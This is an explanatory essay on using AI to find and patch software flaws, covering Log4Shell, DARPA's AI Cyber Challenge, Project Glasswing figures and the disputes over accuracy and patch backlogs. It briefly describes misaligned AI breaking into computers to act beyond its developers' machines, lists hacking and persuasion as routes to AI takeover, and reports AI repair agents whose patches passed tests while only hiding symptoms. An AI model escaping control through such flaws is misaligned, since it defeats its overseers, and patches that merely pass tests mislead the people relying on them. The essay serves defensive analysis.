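# Using AI to harden the world's software against every kind of attacker

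## What is the proposal, and why might one defense work against every attacker?

Nearly all software contains mistakes, and some of them, called vulnerabilities or flaws, let an outsider make a computer do things its owner never allowed. Security engineers have been finding and fixing flaws for decades. As AI systems have become good at reading code, several groups have proposed using AI to find and fix the flaws in the world's important software, rewrite the old parts in safer programming languages, and prove mathematically that the most critical parts do what they should. Making a system harder to break into is called hardening. One such effort, *Project Glasswing*, began in April 2026, when the AI developer Anthropic joined with eleven other organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation.

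Some backers of the proposal claim that it would protect against more than crime. Criminals and the intelligence services of hostile states both break into computers. A misaligned AI (an AI system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend) would presumably have to do the same to act beyond the machines its developers run it on. If all of these attackers use the same flaws, a single effort to fix those flaws would keep them all out. Nobody would need to know in advance which attacker is coming, or to settle how likely misaligned AI is.

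### Log4Shell, from the mistake to the machines that never got the fix

Log4Shell is the nickname of a flaw in Log4j, a free component that programmers build into larger programs written in the language Java. Log4j keeps a log of what a program is doing, such as who tried to sign in, so that engineers can look later. Its maintainers, the people responsible for the project, are volunteers who work under the non-profit Apache Software Foundation. Much of what follows comes from the *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that studied serious computer incidents the way accident investigators study plane crashes.

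In July 2013 the Log4j team reviewed and accepted a feature that a member of the open-source community had requested and written. The feature let Log4j treat certain text inside a log message as an instruction to look something up, through a Java mechanism that can fetch data, and even program code, from another computer. This was a mistake because logs are full of text that strangers supply, such as user names, search terms and the label a browser sends with each request. Anyone who could get text into the log could make Log4j download a program from a computer of their choosing and run it. A program's "attack surface" is the part of it that outsiders can reach and send data to. The feature extended that surface to every text field that a program logged.

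Eight years later, on 24 November 2021, an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba emailed Apache a description of the flaw, a pointer to the faulty code and a basic exploit, which is a working method of taking advantage of a flaw. In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the maintainers about a flaw privately, then publishes it after a deadline. By convention the deadline is 90 days, or around 45 days after a fix appears if that comes sooner, according to Anthropic's May 2026 update on Project Glasswing.

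Apache thought secrecy was impractical for something so widespread, so it worked on the repair in public. Its programmers committed a patch, a change that removes a vulnerability, on 5 December and tagged a test release the next day. On 9 December a Chinese security company, BoundaryX, posted a partly blacked-out screenshot of an exploit on the messaging service WeChat. The Board thought it was reasonable to suppose that someone had worked out the flaw from the test release, but could not confirm this. Apache then rushed out the official fix on 10 December and published the flaw's CVE, its entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, the same day. US government analysts scored the flaw's severity at 10 out of 10.

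Until 10 December the flaw was a zero-day, a vulnerability that an attacker learns of before a fix exists. One company later traced activity from 1 December that looked like someone testing the Alibaba engineer's demonstration, but the Board found no other sign that anyone had used the flaw before the 9th. From the 10th it was an n-day, a vulnerability with a public fix, but a great many machines had not installed that fix.

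Nearly all the known attacks came after disclosure. One company saw a spike of scanning for vulnerable machines less than two hours after the news broke. Five days after disclosure, the internet company Cloudflare was observing 400 exploitation attempts a second, though defenders struggled to tell attackers from researchers who were only checking. A successful attacker gained a foothold, an initial ability to run commands or keep access on someone else's machine. Criminals and governments used the flaw within weeks of each other, and what they did with the foothold varied. Some attackers installed programs that mine cryptocurrency at the owner's expense. Ransomware gangs, who lock up a victim's data and demand payment, used the flaw in the first months of 2022. The Mirai botnet, a network of hijacked household devices, spread through it, and researchers at the security company Check Point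 saw state-backed hackers exploit it as well.

The damage was smaller than many experts had predicted. As of July 2022, the Board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure, but it warned that nobody keeps authoritative figures on exploitation.

The repair took much longer than the emergency. Apache had fixed Log4j in the original project, but such a fix protects nobody until it reaches the products that contain the component, and then the machines that run those products. No list existed of where Log4j was used, so organisations had to search for it. One US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks. Meanwhile, researchers found more flaws in Log4j, and Apache issued three more versions before the end of December, so people who had patched promptly had to patch again. The Cyber Safety Review Board called Log4j an "endemic vulnerability" and expected vulnerable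 copies to remain in systems for perhaps a decade or longer.

### Why one flaw can be everybody's flaw

Programmers rarely write logging or encryption code from scratch. They build on open-source components, whose code anyone may read and reuse. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, observed in June 2026 that it would be hard to find any software or website in daily use that does not rely on open-source code somewhere. It cited Log4Shell and Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption component OpenSSL, as cases where a single defect affected everything built on top. The Log4j defect was in one feature, but thousands of software packages included Log4j, and defenders had to consider hundreds of millions of devices.

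Repairs multiply in the same way. A handful of volunteers fixed one component, and every program that adopts the new version loses the flaw, even if its developers never understood the problem. Anthropic gives this as a reason for starting with companies whose software many others depend on. It argues in the May update that fixing their code lowers the risk for the organisations that rely on it, and so for billions of users.

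When a fix helps everyone, no one in particular has much reason to pay for it. Economists call such a fix a public good, and Log4j's dependence on volunteers is typical of how public goods are supported. Part of AI's appeal is that it might make the labor cheap enough for a few companies, charities or governments to supply it for everyone.

AI systems could do that work in three ways. They can search existing code for flaws and write patches, which is Project Glasswing's main focus. They can translate old code into a memory-safe language, which stops programs from reading or writing memory they should not touch. A proposal called the Great Refactor would do this on a large scale. They can also help with formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification. These methods catch different mistakes. Log4Shell was a flaw in Java code,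 and Java is already memory-safe, so translating it for memory safety would not have helped. A proof would have caught the flaw only if someone had thought to specify that text in a log must never trigger a download.

### Common-mode failure, turned against attackers

The idea that one measure could stop several unrelated attackers has a counterpart in reliability engineering. To make a plant safer, engineers install two pumps where one would do. If each pump fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed, and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million. But if one failure in ten has a cause that disables both pumps, such as a flood in the pump room, both fail together about once in 10,000, roughly a hundred times as often. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when one cause disables several systems that were supposed to back each other up. The first Ariane 5 rocket,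 in 1996, carried two navigation units so that one could take over from the other. Both ran the same software and hit the same error within a fraction of a second, and the rocket broke apart.

The attackers correspond to the pumps, except that the aim here is to make them fail. If criminals, hostile states and misaligned AI all depend on flaws in software, then removing those flaws is a common cause of failure for all three. A common-mode defense works against every kind of attacker because they all depend on the same thing, whereas police work is aimed at criminals, deterrence and diplomacy at hostile states, and alignment research at misaligned AI. The flood mattered because it accounted for a tenth of the pump failures, and hardening likewise matters to the extent that each attacker's options depend on software flaws.

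### Who makes the case

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has made the broadest version of the argument. He set out his program in late 2023 in "My techno-optimism", an essay that, as Fortune (2023) reported, answered a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. He returned to it in *d/acc* (2025). The name stands for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technology while favoring the kinds that protect people over those that harm them, and the kinds that spread power over those that concentrate it.

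Each part of the name reflects Buterin's objection to a rival policy. He tells people who would speed everything up that a world where attack is easier than defense faces a constant risk of catastrophe, or of a self-appointed protector who never gives up power. He tells those who would entrust safety to a central authority that such authorities are often the source of the danger. He thinks slowing down gives up large benefits and rewards whoever cheats.

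Computer security is one of several fields in the program, along with defenses against pandemics and manipulation. Buterin lists hacking, engineered disease and persuasion as ways an AI could take over the world, and pairs each with a defense. He says that formal verification and secure software would make civilization less vulnerable to cyberattacks, possibly including attacks by superintelligent AI. The idea that one defense might work against every attacker is clearest where he asks for technology that keeps people safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge".

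He also addresses the objection he found most compelling, raised by AI safety researchers, that powerful AI may arrive within a few years, before defenses are ready. To buy time, he would favor legal liability for AI harms and, if that proved too weak, hardware controls that could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. He considers both stopgaps, because computation that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later, and he wants the extra time used to develop defensive technology. One of his liability ideas directly targets hardening by making owners of equipment liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to cause catastrophic harm. By May 2026, Bankless (2026) reported, he was arguing that AI-assisted formal verification would become one of the most important tools in security, even as AI made flaws easier to find. Kokotajlo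 (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, shares the preference for defenses of this kind but disputes that they would suffice against superintelligence.

Anthropic's stated aims are narrower and more urgent. It says it announced Project Glasswing because its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans, and it expected other developers to have similar models before long. To let defenders use the model first, Anthropic gave access to its launch partners and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. In October 2026 it announced that the project's members would move into a wider access program for security professionals. Anthropic hopes to give defenders "a durable advantage",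 and in its May update it looks forward to a world where hacking is far less common. In the original announcement, it names criminals and states such as China, Iran, North Korea and Russia as attackers but does not mention misaligned AI, so the claim that hardening also protects against misaligned AI rests on arguments like Buterin's.

### The argument in five premises

Put together, the case for a common-mode defense needs five things to be true.

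1. *Criminals, hostile states and misaligned AI systems all need access to machines they do not own.* If some attacker can do its harm without such access, hardening is beside the point for that attacker. A fraudster who talks a victim into a bank transfer never touches the bank's computers. An AI system whose developer already runs it on plenty of hardware may not need anyone else's.

2. *They mostly get that access through flaws in software.* Suppose instead that they mostly use stolen passwords, bribed employees or tricked users. Then hardening may still hinder every kind of attacker, but it hinders none of them much.

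3. *AI can remove nearly all such flaws.* The words "nearly all" matter because an attacker may need only one that works. If enough flaws survive, the attackers with the best tools will find them, and hardening will keep out the petty criminal while the intelligence service or the very capable AI still gets in.

4. *The fixes reach the machines that matter.* If they do not, patches may even leave those machines worse off, since attackers can compare the old code with the new and work out what was wrong. The hard cases are legacy code, which is software still in use whose authors, tools or vendor support are old or gone, and embedded code, which is the software inside devices such as routers, medical equipment and industrial controllers.

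5. *Attackers have no equally good way round.* Premise 2 concerns what attackers do now, and this one concerns what they would do once flaws became scarce. If they can switch methods cheaply, break-ins recover and the program has bought only a delay. One possible detour is to hijack the accounts and systems through which maintainers release their code, as happened in the self-spreading Shai-Hulud and Miasma attacks of September 2025 and June 2026 that the Atlantic Council describes.

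Premises 3 and 4 are about code and machines, so much the same evidence applies whoever is attacking. The other three are about the attackers, and each needs separate support for criminals, states and misaligned AI. These premises can also hold for one kind of attacker and fail for another. If states had a good way around hardened software and criminals did not, hardening would still be worth paying for, but for the ordinary reason that it reduces crime.

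## How well can AI find the flaws in existing software?

The third premise is that AI can remove nearly all the flaws an attacker could use, which requires finding them first. An AI bug-finder can miss flaws, leaving them for attackers to use, or report flaws that don't exist, wasting the time of the people who would fix the real ones. Most published figures cover false reports, because these are far easier to measure than missed flaws. An engineer can check whether a report is right, but counting the missed flaws would require knowing how many a real program contains, which nobody does.

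Programmers call any mistake in a program a bug, but only some bugs are vulnerabilities. Much of the argument over AI's record depends on which bugs people count as vulnerabilities.

### How the search works

Suppose a program opens picture files, and each file records the length of its caption. The program sets aside a fixed amount of memory for the caption, then copies in that many characters. If the recorded length is larger than the space set aside, the extra characters overwrite whatever is next to the caption in memory, and an attacker who chooses those characters may be able to take over the program.

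Before AI, engineers had two automatic ways of finding such a mistake. One is fuzzing, which means feeding the program enormous numbers of randomly altered files and watching for a crash. It is cheap to run, and every crash comes with the file that caused it. But if captions are compressed, or the file has to follow a complicated format, the program rejects nearly every random file before running the faulty line. *The zero-days are numbered*, a post by Firefox's maker, Mozilla, calls the resulting coverage uneven, because some parts of the code are harder to fuzz than others.

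Static analysis examines code without running it, usually by matching it against known dangerous patterns, such as a copy with no length check nearby. It covers code that fuzzing never reaches. But it handles context poorly, so it may flag a copy even when another part of the program has already checked the length.

An AI system works more like a human security researcher, who reads the code and reasons about it. Designs differ, but a typical search goes like this:

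1. *Map the code.* The system works out what the program's parts are and how they call one another. The tools that Anthropic shares with security teams also list likely targets and divide the scanning among several copies of the model.
2. *Pick entry points.* These are the places where outside data comes in, such as the function that opens a picture file.
3. *Form a hypothesis.* The model follows the data from the entry point through the code and looks for a step that trusts something it shouldn't. Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* contrasts this tracing of data across files with a search for known patterns. Here the hypothesis would be that nothing compares the stated caption length with the space available.
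4. *Build the program.* The system compiles the code with added checks, called sanitizers, that halt the program as soon as it misuses memory.
5. *Write an input that makes it fail.* The model usually writes a short script that generates the file. If the program survives, the model looks at which lines ran, sometimes through a debugger, and tries again.
6. *Check the finding.* The system runs the input again, discards duplicates, and may ask a model to judge whether the problem is real. Then it writes a report, often with a severity rating and a proposed patch.

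Some systems stop after step 3 and report the hypothesis, which is quicker but leaves more for a human to check.

Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a free component that transfers data over the internet and runs in billions of devices. He has tried many of these tools on his own code. The Japanese technology site @IT's *curl作者がクローズドの「Mythos」による17万8000行のコード分析結果を公開* (2026) lists what he thinks AI tools do better than older static analysis. They can detect when a comment doesn't match what the code does, and they can check code for platforms where the older tools could not run. They can also draw on knowledge of how third-party components should be used and what internet protocol specifications require. Most of that knowledge comes from outside the code, so a list of patterns would not contain it.

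### A contest with known answers

Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a previously unknown memory flaw in the widely used database SQLite in late 2024, and in August 2025 Google announced a first batch of 20 flaws that the agent had found in open-source software. These early finds showed that an AI system could discover real flaws, but not how many it missed. To measure that, testers have to plant flaws in a program and count how many the system finds.

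DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested how well AI can find software flaws in its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest that ended in August 2025. Seven finalist teams ran their systems for about 143 hours with no human help. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in real open-source projects, including curl and Log4j. They wrote most of these by hand, modelled on past flaws, so that an AI model could not rely on memorised answers. Forty of the flaws were in C, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves, and 23 were in Java.

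In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, the teams together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws, or 86 percent, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). At the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found 37 percent. DARPA reported that the teams in the final also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Zhang, Park and colleagues, whose group includes competitors, later analyzed the final in *SoK* (2026) and counted 25 such flaws in ten projects.

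To see how much AI had contributed, Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzing, with generous computing time and no AI, on the same 63 planted flaws. It found 30 of the 40 flaws in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, or 34 in total. The finalists' systems found 22 flaws that fuzzing could not, and Zhang and colleagues credit most of that advantage to language models. The models could work out a file format from the code that reads it, or construct an input that would still be dangerous after the program decompressed or decoded it. Most teams combined the two methods, giving the fuzzer the model's inputs that had nearly triggered a flaw as starting points.

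The contest was easier than real life in two ways. The organisers supplied ready-made test programs that fed data into the code, so the systems did not have to choose entry points from scratch. And 15 of the 22 flaws that only the AI-based systems found were in tasks that pointed the systems to a recent change in the code. Searching a few hundred changed lines is much less work than searching a whole project.

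DARPA's best-known figure from the final is an average cost of about $152 per task. This is not the price of finding a flaw, because a successful task could be proof of a flaw, a patch, a verdict on someone else's report, or a bundle linking these, according to the results slides, Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. The slides put total spending on computing and AI models at $359,000. Divided by the 54 planted flaws found, that is about $6,600 each, which is still cheap compared with weeks of an expert's time, though the money also paid for patches and for seven teams working on the same software.

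#### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

The systems also had to repair what they found. They patched 43 of the 63 planted flaws and took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. Zhang and colleagues examined how far automatic tests can be trusted to judge patches. They gave two general-purpose repair agents the flaws and inputs that triggered them, then had experts read every patch that compiled, stopped the crash and passed the project's own tests. The experts rejected 20 of 53 patches from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and 26 of 57 from a simpler agent.

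Some of the rejected patches hid the symptom, for example by cutting off an endless loop after a fixed number of rounds without fixing what made it endless. Others closed one route to the flaw and left another open. One stopped a crash in an image library but gave pictures the wrong colors at their edges. The top two teams did better, getting roughly 16 to 21 percent of their patches wrong. Their systems tested each patch against several triggering inputs, or had a model criticize failed attempts.

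All of these systems ran on models from 2025 that newer ones have since surpassed, so the error rates are probably out of date. The lesson about testing should last longer, because a project's tests cover only what its programmers thought to test, and a patch can break something else.

### Results on real software in 2026

The largest published gain is Mozilla's. Early in 2026, it scanned Firefox with Claude Opus 4.6 and fixed 22 flaws in version 148 as a result. It then used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind Project Glasswing, and fixed 271 in version 150. *Mythos har hittat defekt i Curl*, in the Swedish trade paper Elektroniktidningen, reports that 180 of these were high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Mozilla says that in 2025 a single such flaw in well-defended software would have been an emergency.

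These are strong results because Mozilla's own engineers accepted the findings and changed the code. The jump from 22 to 271 is harder to interpret because Mozilla did not publish how much scanning went into each number. Some of the difference may come from a longer search or better tools around the model.

Cloudflare's result is harder to check. Anthropic reports that Cloudflare used Mythos Preview to find 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity, and that Cloudflare's team considers the model's false alarm rate lower than that of human testers. Most of the project's other early partners each found hundreds of high or critical flaws within a month. These are companies' judgements of their own private code, reported by the company that sells the model.

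Other developers' tools have also found flaws, on a smaller scale. Before anyone ran Mythos Preview on curl, Stenberg's team had used OpenAI's Codex Security and tools from two security companies, AISLE and ZeroPath. @IT reports that these led to 200 to 300 bug fixes over eight to ten months. In his May post, Stenberg (2026) estimated that "probably a dozen or more" of the findings had become CVEs. After the AI Cyber Challenge ended, DARPA paid the finalists to use their systems on important open-source software, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that they had found 83 more flaws by March 2026.

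The people who receive the reports also noticed a change. In January 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for reported flaws. ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions* (2026) reports that seven submissions had arrived within sixteen hours and none described a vulnerability. By April, the worthless reports had largely disappeared and curl was receiving a stream of good ones, nearly all written with AI. Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* reports that maintainers of glibc, Vim and Node.js, three other widely used open-source projects, said much the same in a discussion. The Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* describes Mythos-based scans of two Apache projects as specific and well reasoned, though a donation from Anthropic pays for the foundation's scanning work.

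The improvement isn't limited to one model. Stenberg thinks the excitement about Mythos Preview in particular was mostly marketing. Someone with access used it to scan curl's 178,000 lines in May, and the scan report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. But Stenberg thinks highly of AI tools in general, and has said that projects that don't use them are leaving flaws for attackers to find. Finding one flaw in curl is compatible with finding 271 in Firefox, because curl is much smaller and had already been checked with several AI tools by May.

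### Why 94 percent and 11 percent can both be right

Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models find in open-source software. By 2 November 2026 the models had produced 37,966 candidates, meaning crashes or suspected flaws counted before any human checked them. Six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2 percent.

Three days later, curl received a batch of 45 claimed vulnerabilities from OSS Scanner, a free Anthropic service that scans open-source projects whose maintainers sign up. The security company VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined curl's verdicts before the team had finished its review. By then, curl had rejected 19 of the 34 reports it had published and had not yet assessed nine. VulnCheck took this as a reason to doubt the 94.2 percent figure.

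Of the scanner's 45 reports on curl, 41 (91 percent) pointed to real problems in the code. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that his team accepted five of the 45 (11 percent) as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and that another 36 were ordinary bugs worth fixing. Three of the remaining four were not bugs. The last described curl's safe behavior as the problem and proposed a change that would have created the flaw it warned about.

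Most of the gap therefore comes from what people count as a success. In two other checks of Anthropic's findings, most reports also described real bugs, but fewer passed a stricter test.

| Source | Findings checked | Real bugs | Stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2026 | 6,376 reviewed by outside firms | 94.2% | None |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | 1,752 that the model rated high or critical | 90.6% | 62.4% confirmed as high or critical |
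| Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) | 97 rated high or critical by an early OSS Scanner | 99% | 88% met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure |
| Stenberg, November 2026 | 45 sent to curl | 91% | 11% accepted as vulnerabilities |

Anthropic defines a true positive generously. Its glossary, *About this dashboard* (2026), includes duplicates and findings that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, perhaps because outsiders can't normally reach the code or because the project never promised to resist that attack. Anthropic says it counts these because the outside firms see a finding before anyone knows what the maintainer will decide. It also admits that the firms sometimes make mistakes, and it calls the number of patches (629 by early November) a more reliable but slow measure.

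Counting duplicates matters more as AI tools spread, because people using different tools keep finding the same flaws. VulnCheck objects that the true positive rate rose between September and November while the number of findings marked as duplicates went from 2 to 1,670. Both can happen under Anthropic's definition, which counts duplicates as true positives because they are still real bugs. But this means the 94.2 percent true positive rate is not the share of findings that were new to maintainers.

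The two groups of findings also differed in severity from the start. The outside firms give priority to findings of high and critical severity, while the scanner had rated 44 of the 45 findings sent to curl as low and one as medium. Curl had also recently raised its standard for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. Even allowing for that, the scanner classified too many plain bugs as vulnerabilities. Stenberg says plain bugs made up 80 percent of this batch, compared with about 43 percent of the vulnerability reports curl received earlier in 2026.

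Finally, no human had looked at the curl reports before they arrived. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic set up OSS Scanner because human checking had become a bottleneck, and the scanner leaves the checking to maintainers who volunteer for it. This is becoming normal. Of the 5,087 findings Anthropic had reported to maintainers by November, it had sent 3,225 without an outside check, so the 94.2 percent figure doesn't directly cover them.

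The unreviewed reports are useful but tiring for a maintainer. Stenberg found them much too long. A few of the proposed patches were almost exactly right, but more often his team had to study the report and write the fix themselves. No user had ever run into many of these bugs, and he is considering leaving the program if the findings stay so minor. He still rejects the advice to ignore AI-generated reports, which he calls "typically accurate and correct" in *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026). Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports the encryption component that Heartbleed affected, also told Help Net Security that AI reports had been appalling 18 months earlier, but that Anthropic's, including raw model output, were now as good as people's and sometimes better.

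VulnCheck also raises doubt about the value of the findings. It has traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic and knows of only two that attackers have exploited. This is weak evidence either way, because defenders look for flaws in order to fix them first, which gives attackers less chance to exploit them.

### What the systems still miss

The best direct evidence on missed flaws is still the AI Cyber Challenge, because the organisers knew which flaws were there. Two of the flaws that neither fuzzing nor any finalist found were in curl, behind several steps of scrambling or encryption. To reach them, a model had to work backwards through every step correctly, and errors accumulated. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving models tools to check each step, though newer models may not need them.

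Another group of flaws made programs freeze or run out of memory. Freezes look much alike from the outside, so the systems tended to treat several different flaws as one. A freeze that was easy to trigger could also stop the search before it reached deeper code.

Other misses had nothing to do with the model's intelligence. The network analysis program Wireshark took up about a terabyte of disk space when built for testing, which probably crashed some teams' systems. One flaw appeared only when the same input ran twice, so systems that tried each input once discarded a correct answer. A better model won't help if the software around it can't build the program, and many older programs are awkward to build.

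On real code, AI's clearest weakness is judging what a program is supposed to do. Three of the five vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview reported in curl in May were limits that curl's documentation already described. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic itself warns its scanner can misunderstand a project's security assumptions. Such misunderstandings produce false alarms, but they could also hide real flaws. Log4Shell, for example, came from a feature that worked as its author intended, and the mistake was letting untrusted text reach it. A scanner that misjudges which text is untrusted could miss a flaw like that.

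AI systems do find flaws of this more logical kind. Anthropic's public list includes a way to bypass the login of the chat program Rocket.Chat, and failures in the encryption component wolfSSL to check certificates, the digital documents that prove a website's identity. Mozilla says it has found no category or complexity of flaw that human experts can find and Mythos Preview can't, though this is one experienced team's judgement about one program. Mozilla also saw no flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, and Stenberg reports new examples of familiar mistakes but no new kinds.

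A single AI scan can also miss flaws of a familiar kind, and a rising benchmark score doesn't measure how many remain in real software. *Anthropic lancia OSS Scanner, scansioni di sicurezza gratuite con l’IA* (2026) repeats Anthropic's claim that models went from finding under 20 percent of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic test, in early 2025 to over 85 percent in 2026. Curl is a harder test, because people and tools have searched it for years. The May scan with Mythos Preview found one vulnerability and about 20 other bugs. Six months later, OSS Scanner found five vulnerabilities and 36 more bugs in curl. Some of the code was probably new by then, and the later scan may have covered more of it, but a clean result from one AI scan is poor evidence that the next one will find nothing.

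## Can flaws be fixed as fast as they are found?

Open-source maintainers cannot yet fix flaws as fast as they are found. Between May and November 2026, Anthropic reported flaws to them more than six times as fast as they released fixes. Companies repairing their own code seem to have moved much faster, which suggests that open-source projects mainly lack people with the time and authority to change the code.

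### From a crash to a release

The picture program from earlier copies a caption into memory without checking that it fits. An AI system has found this flaw and produced a file that crashes the program. No user is safer until somebody reproduces the crash, checks that nobody has already reported it, judges how serious it is, tells the maintainers, writes a patch, tests it and releases a new version.

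AI systems are good at reproducing crashes, because it is clear whether a crash has happened. Checking for duplicate reports has become harder. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the private security mailing list for its kernel (the core of the operating system) "almost entirely unmanageable". Infosecurity Magazine reports that different researchers were submitting the same flaws because they were using the same AI tools.

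Severity depends on how people use the program. A caption overflow matters a lot on a website that opens strangers' pictures, but hardly at all in a tool that only opens its owner's. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that, of the findings both Claude and the maintainers scored, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that severely.

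The patch might be a single line that compares the caption's length with the space available. But the maintainers have to choose what happens to a caption that is too long. The program could cut it short, set aside more memory, or refuse to open the picture, though refusing might leave people unable to open archived files they still need. The maintainers also have to look for the same mistake elsewhere in the code.

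People still make most of these decisions. According to Infosecurity Magazine, an experienced engineer at OpenSSL has to investigate each report, judge the risk, build and test any fix, and decide how and when to disclose the flaw. A false report can take longer than a true one, because it is often harder to show that something can't be exploited than that it can. In May, The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* reported that high and critical flaws took an average of two weeks to fix.

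### What happened to 37,966 findings

Anthropic's dashboard of open-source findings also tracks them through these steps. By 2 November 2026, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates, and maintainers had released fixes for 629 of the 5,087 findings reported to them. The May figures come from Anthropic and The Decoder, and the daily averages are calculated from the two dates.

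| | 22 May | 2 November | Average added per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 | 91 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 21 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 | 13 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | 3 |

The number of reported but unpatched findings grew from 1,499 to 4,458. At three patches a day, maintainers would need about four years to fix them all, even if Anthropic sent no more reports.

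Not all 4,458 reports describe open holes. Maintainers reject some and treat others as ordinary bugs, as curl's maintainers did, and some of the rejected ones will never get a patch. Many of the reports are also recent. The share patched rose from 6 percent in May to 12 percent in November.

The older reports are a better test of whether maintainers are merely taking their time. Anthropic had sent 1,596 reports by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches had been for those reports, 967 reports (61 percent) would still have had no known patch more than five months later. The true share is probably higher, because some of the patches must have been for later reports.

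Maintainers are also leaving more reports unanswered. They had acknowledged 91 percent by May but only 71 percent by November, and the number without a reply rose from 145 to 1,452. Some of those reports had probably just arrived, but maintainers with too much to read would likely also reply slowly.

Anthropic has sped up its reporting partly by skipping outside review. Of the 3,491 reports it sent after 22 May, 2,096 went straight to maintainers, some of whom had asked for unreviewed findings.

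Checked findings have been piling up too. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 by November, but only 1,862 reports had gone out after their review. Some of the rest are duplicates, and Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report many of the others. The delay wastes work when somebody else patches a flaw before Anthropic reports it, which Garrity found had happened in 18 cases. If nobody else finds the flaw, it stays open while the report waits.

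### 629 fixes or 217?

VulnCheck counted far fewer fixes. In November, it found that Anthropic had marked 217 findings as fixed, only 15 more than two months earlier, while adding nearly 12,000 new ones. VulnCheck took this as a sign that fixing had almost stopped.

The 217 comes from Anthropic's ledger, which has one entry per finding, and the 629 comes from the dashboard's totals. The two sources already differed in September, when Garrity, who tracks the project for VulnCheck, saw 421 patches on the dashboard and 202 fixed findings in the ledger. He suspected that Anthropic had used AI to help compile the ledger and had not checked it well.

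There may be a more innocent explanation. Anthropic keeps the name of the affected project secret until the disclosure window closes. If it also waits until then to mark a finding as fixed, the ledger would trail the dashboard by months. In describing the ledger, Anthropic doesn't say whether it waits. On the dashboard, it counts a flaw as fixed once maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report.

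The ledger count is probably too low. VulnCheck traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger, and projects usually publish a CVE when they release a fix. The dashboard total rose by 208 between VulnCheck's two counts, so if the dashboard is right, patching had not stalled.

VulnCheck also compares the number of fixes with all 37,966 candidates, although maintainers had never heard of most of them. Comparing fixes with reports makes more sense, but even then only about one report in eight has led to a known patch. Outsiders can't confirm the 629 because the project's name is still hidden in so many of the ledger's entries. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Bruce Schneier complained about this kind of secrecy after the May figures came out and found it strange that so few of the flaws had patches.

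### Why open source lags behind companies

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons why maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 high and critical flaws it had reported to them. Most reports were still inside the 90-day disclosure window, so more patches would soon follow. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and Anthropic has to search for those patches itself, so it probably misses some. Finally, its reports were adding work for maintainers who already had too much to do, and several had asked it to slow down.

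The 90-day window can no longer explain much of the delay, at least for reports sent by May, because theirs ended in August. Some fixes may not have been announced, but there would have to be hundreds of them to make much difference. The remaining explanation is the overload, and there is a good deal of other evidence for it.

Companies can fix their own code much more easily. Claude Security, the Anthropic product that scans a customer's code and suggests patches, helped its users fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, according to Anthropic. That is about 100 a day, or roughly thirty times the later rate of fixes for Anthropic's open-source reports. In a single monthly update, Microsoft fixed 16 Windows flaws that its MDASH system had found, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft's MDASH AI System Finds 16 Windows Flaws Fixed in Patch Tuesday* (2026). Two were critical and could let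 an attacker run programs on someone else's machine.

A company's engineers are paid to maintain its own code and can start on a fix as soon as the scanner finds a flaw, without having to persuade a stranger that the report is worth reading. By June, many partners were also using Mythos Preview to write their patches, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

The company figures are hard to check, though. Anthropic's total covers an unknown number of firms and doesn't show how many flaws they left unfixed, how serious the fixed ones were, or how many of the patches were good. Those firms probably made some progress, but 2,100 patches in three weeks doesn't establish that they are keeping up with what their scanners find. Their products also contain open-source components, so they still depend on volunteers for some repairs.

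### Can AI write the patches?

AI can write plausible patches with little effort, and some of them work. Google's repair agent, CodeMender, contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects between April and October 2025, some with as many as 4.5 million lines of code, according to *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026). That is about ten fixes a month, but the figure counts only successes, so it doesn't show how often such tools fail.

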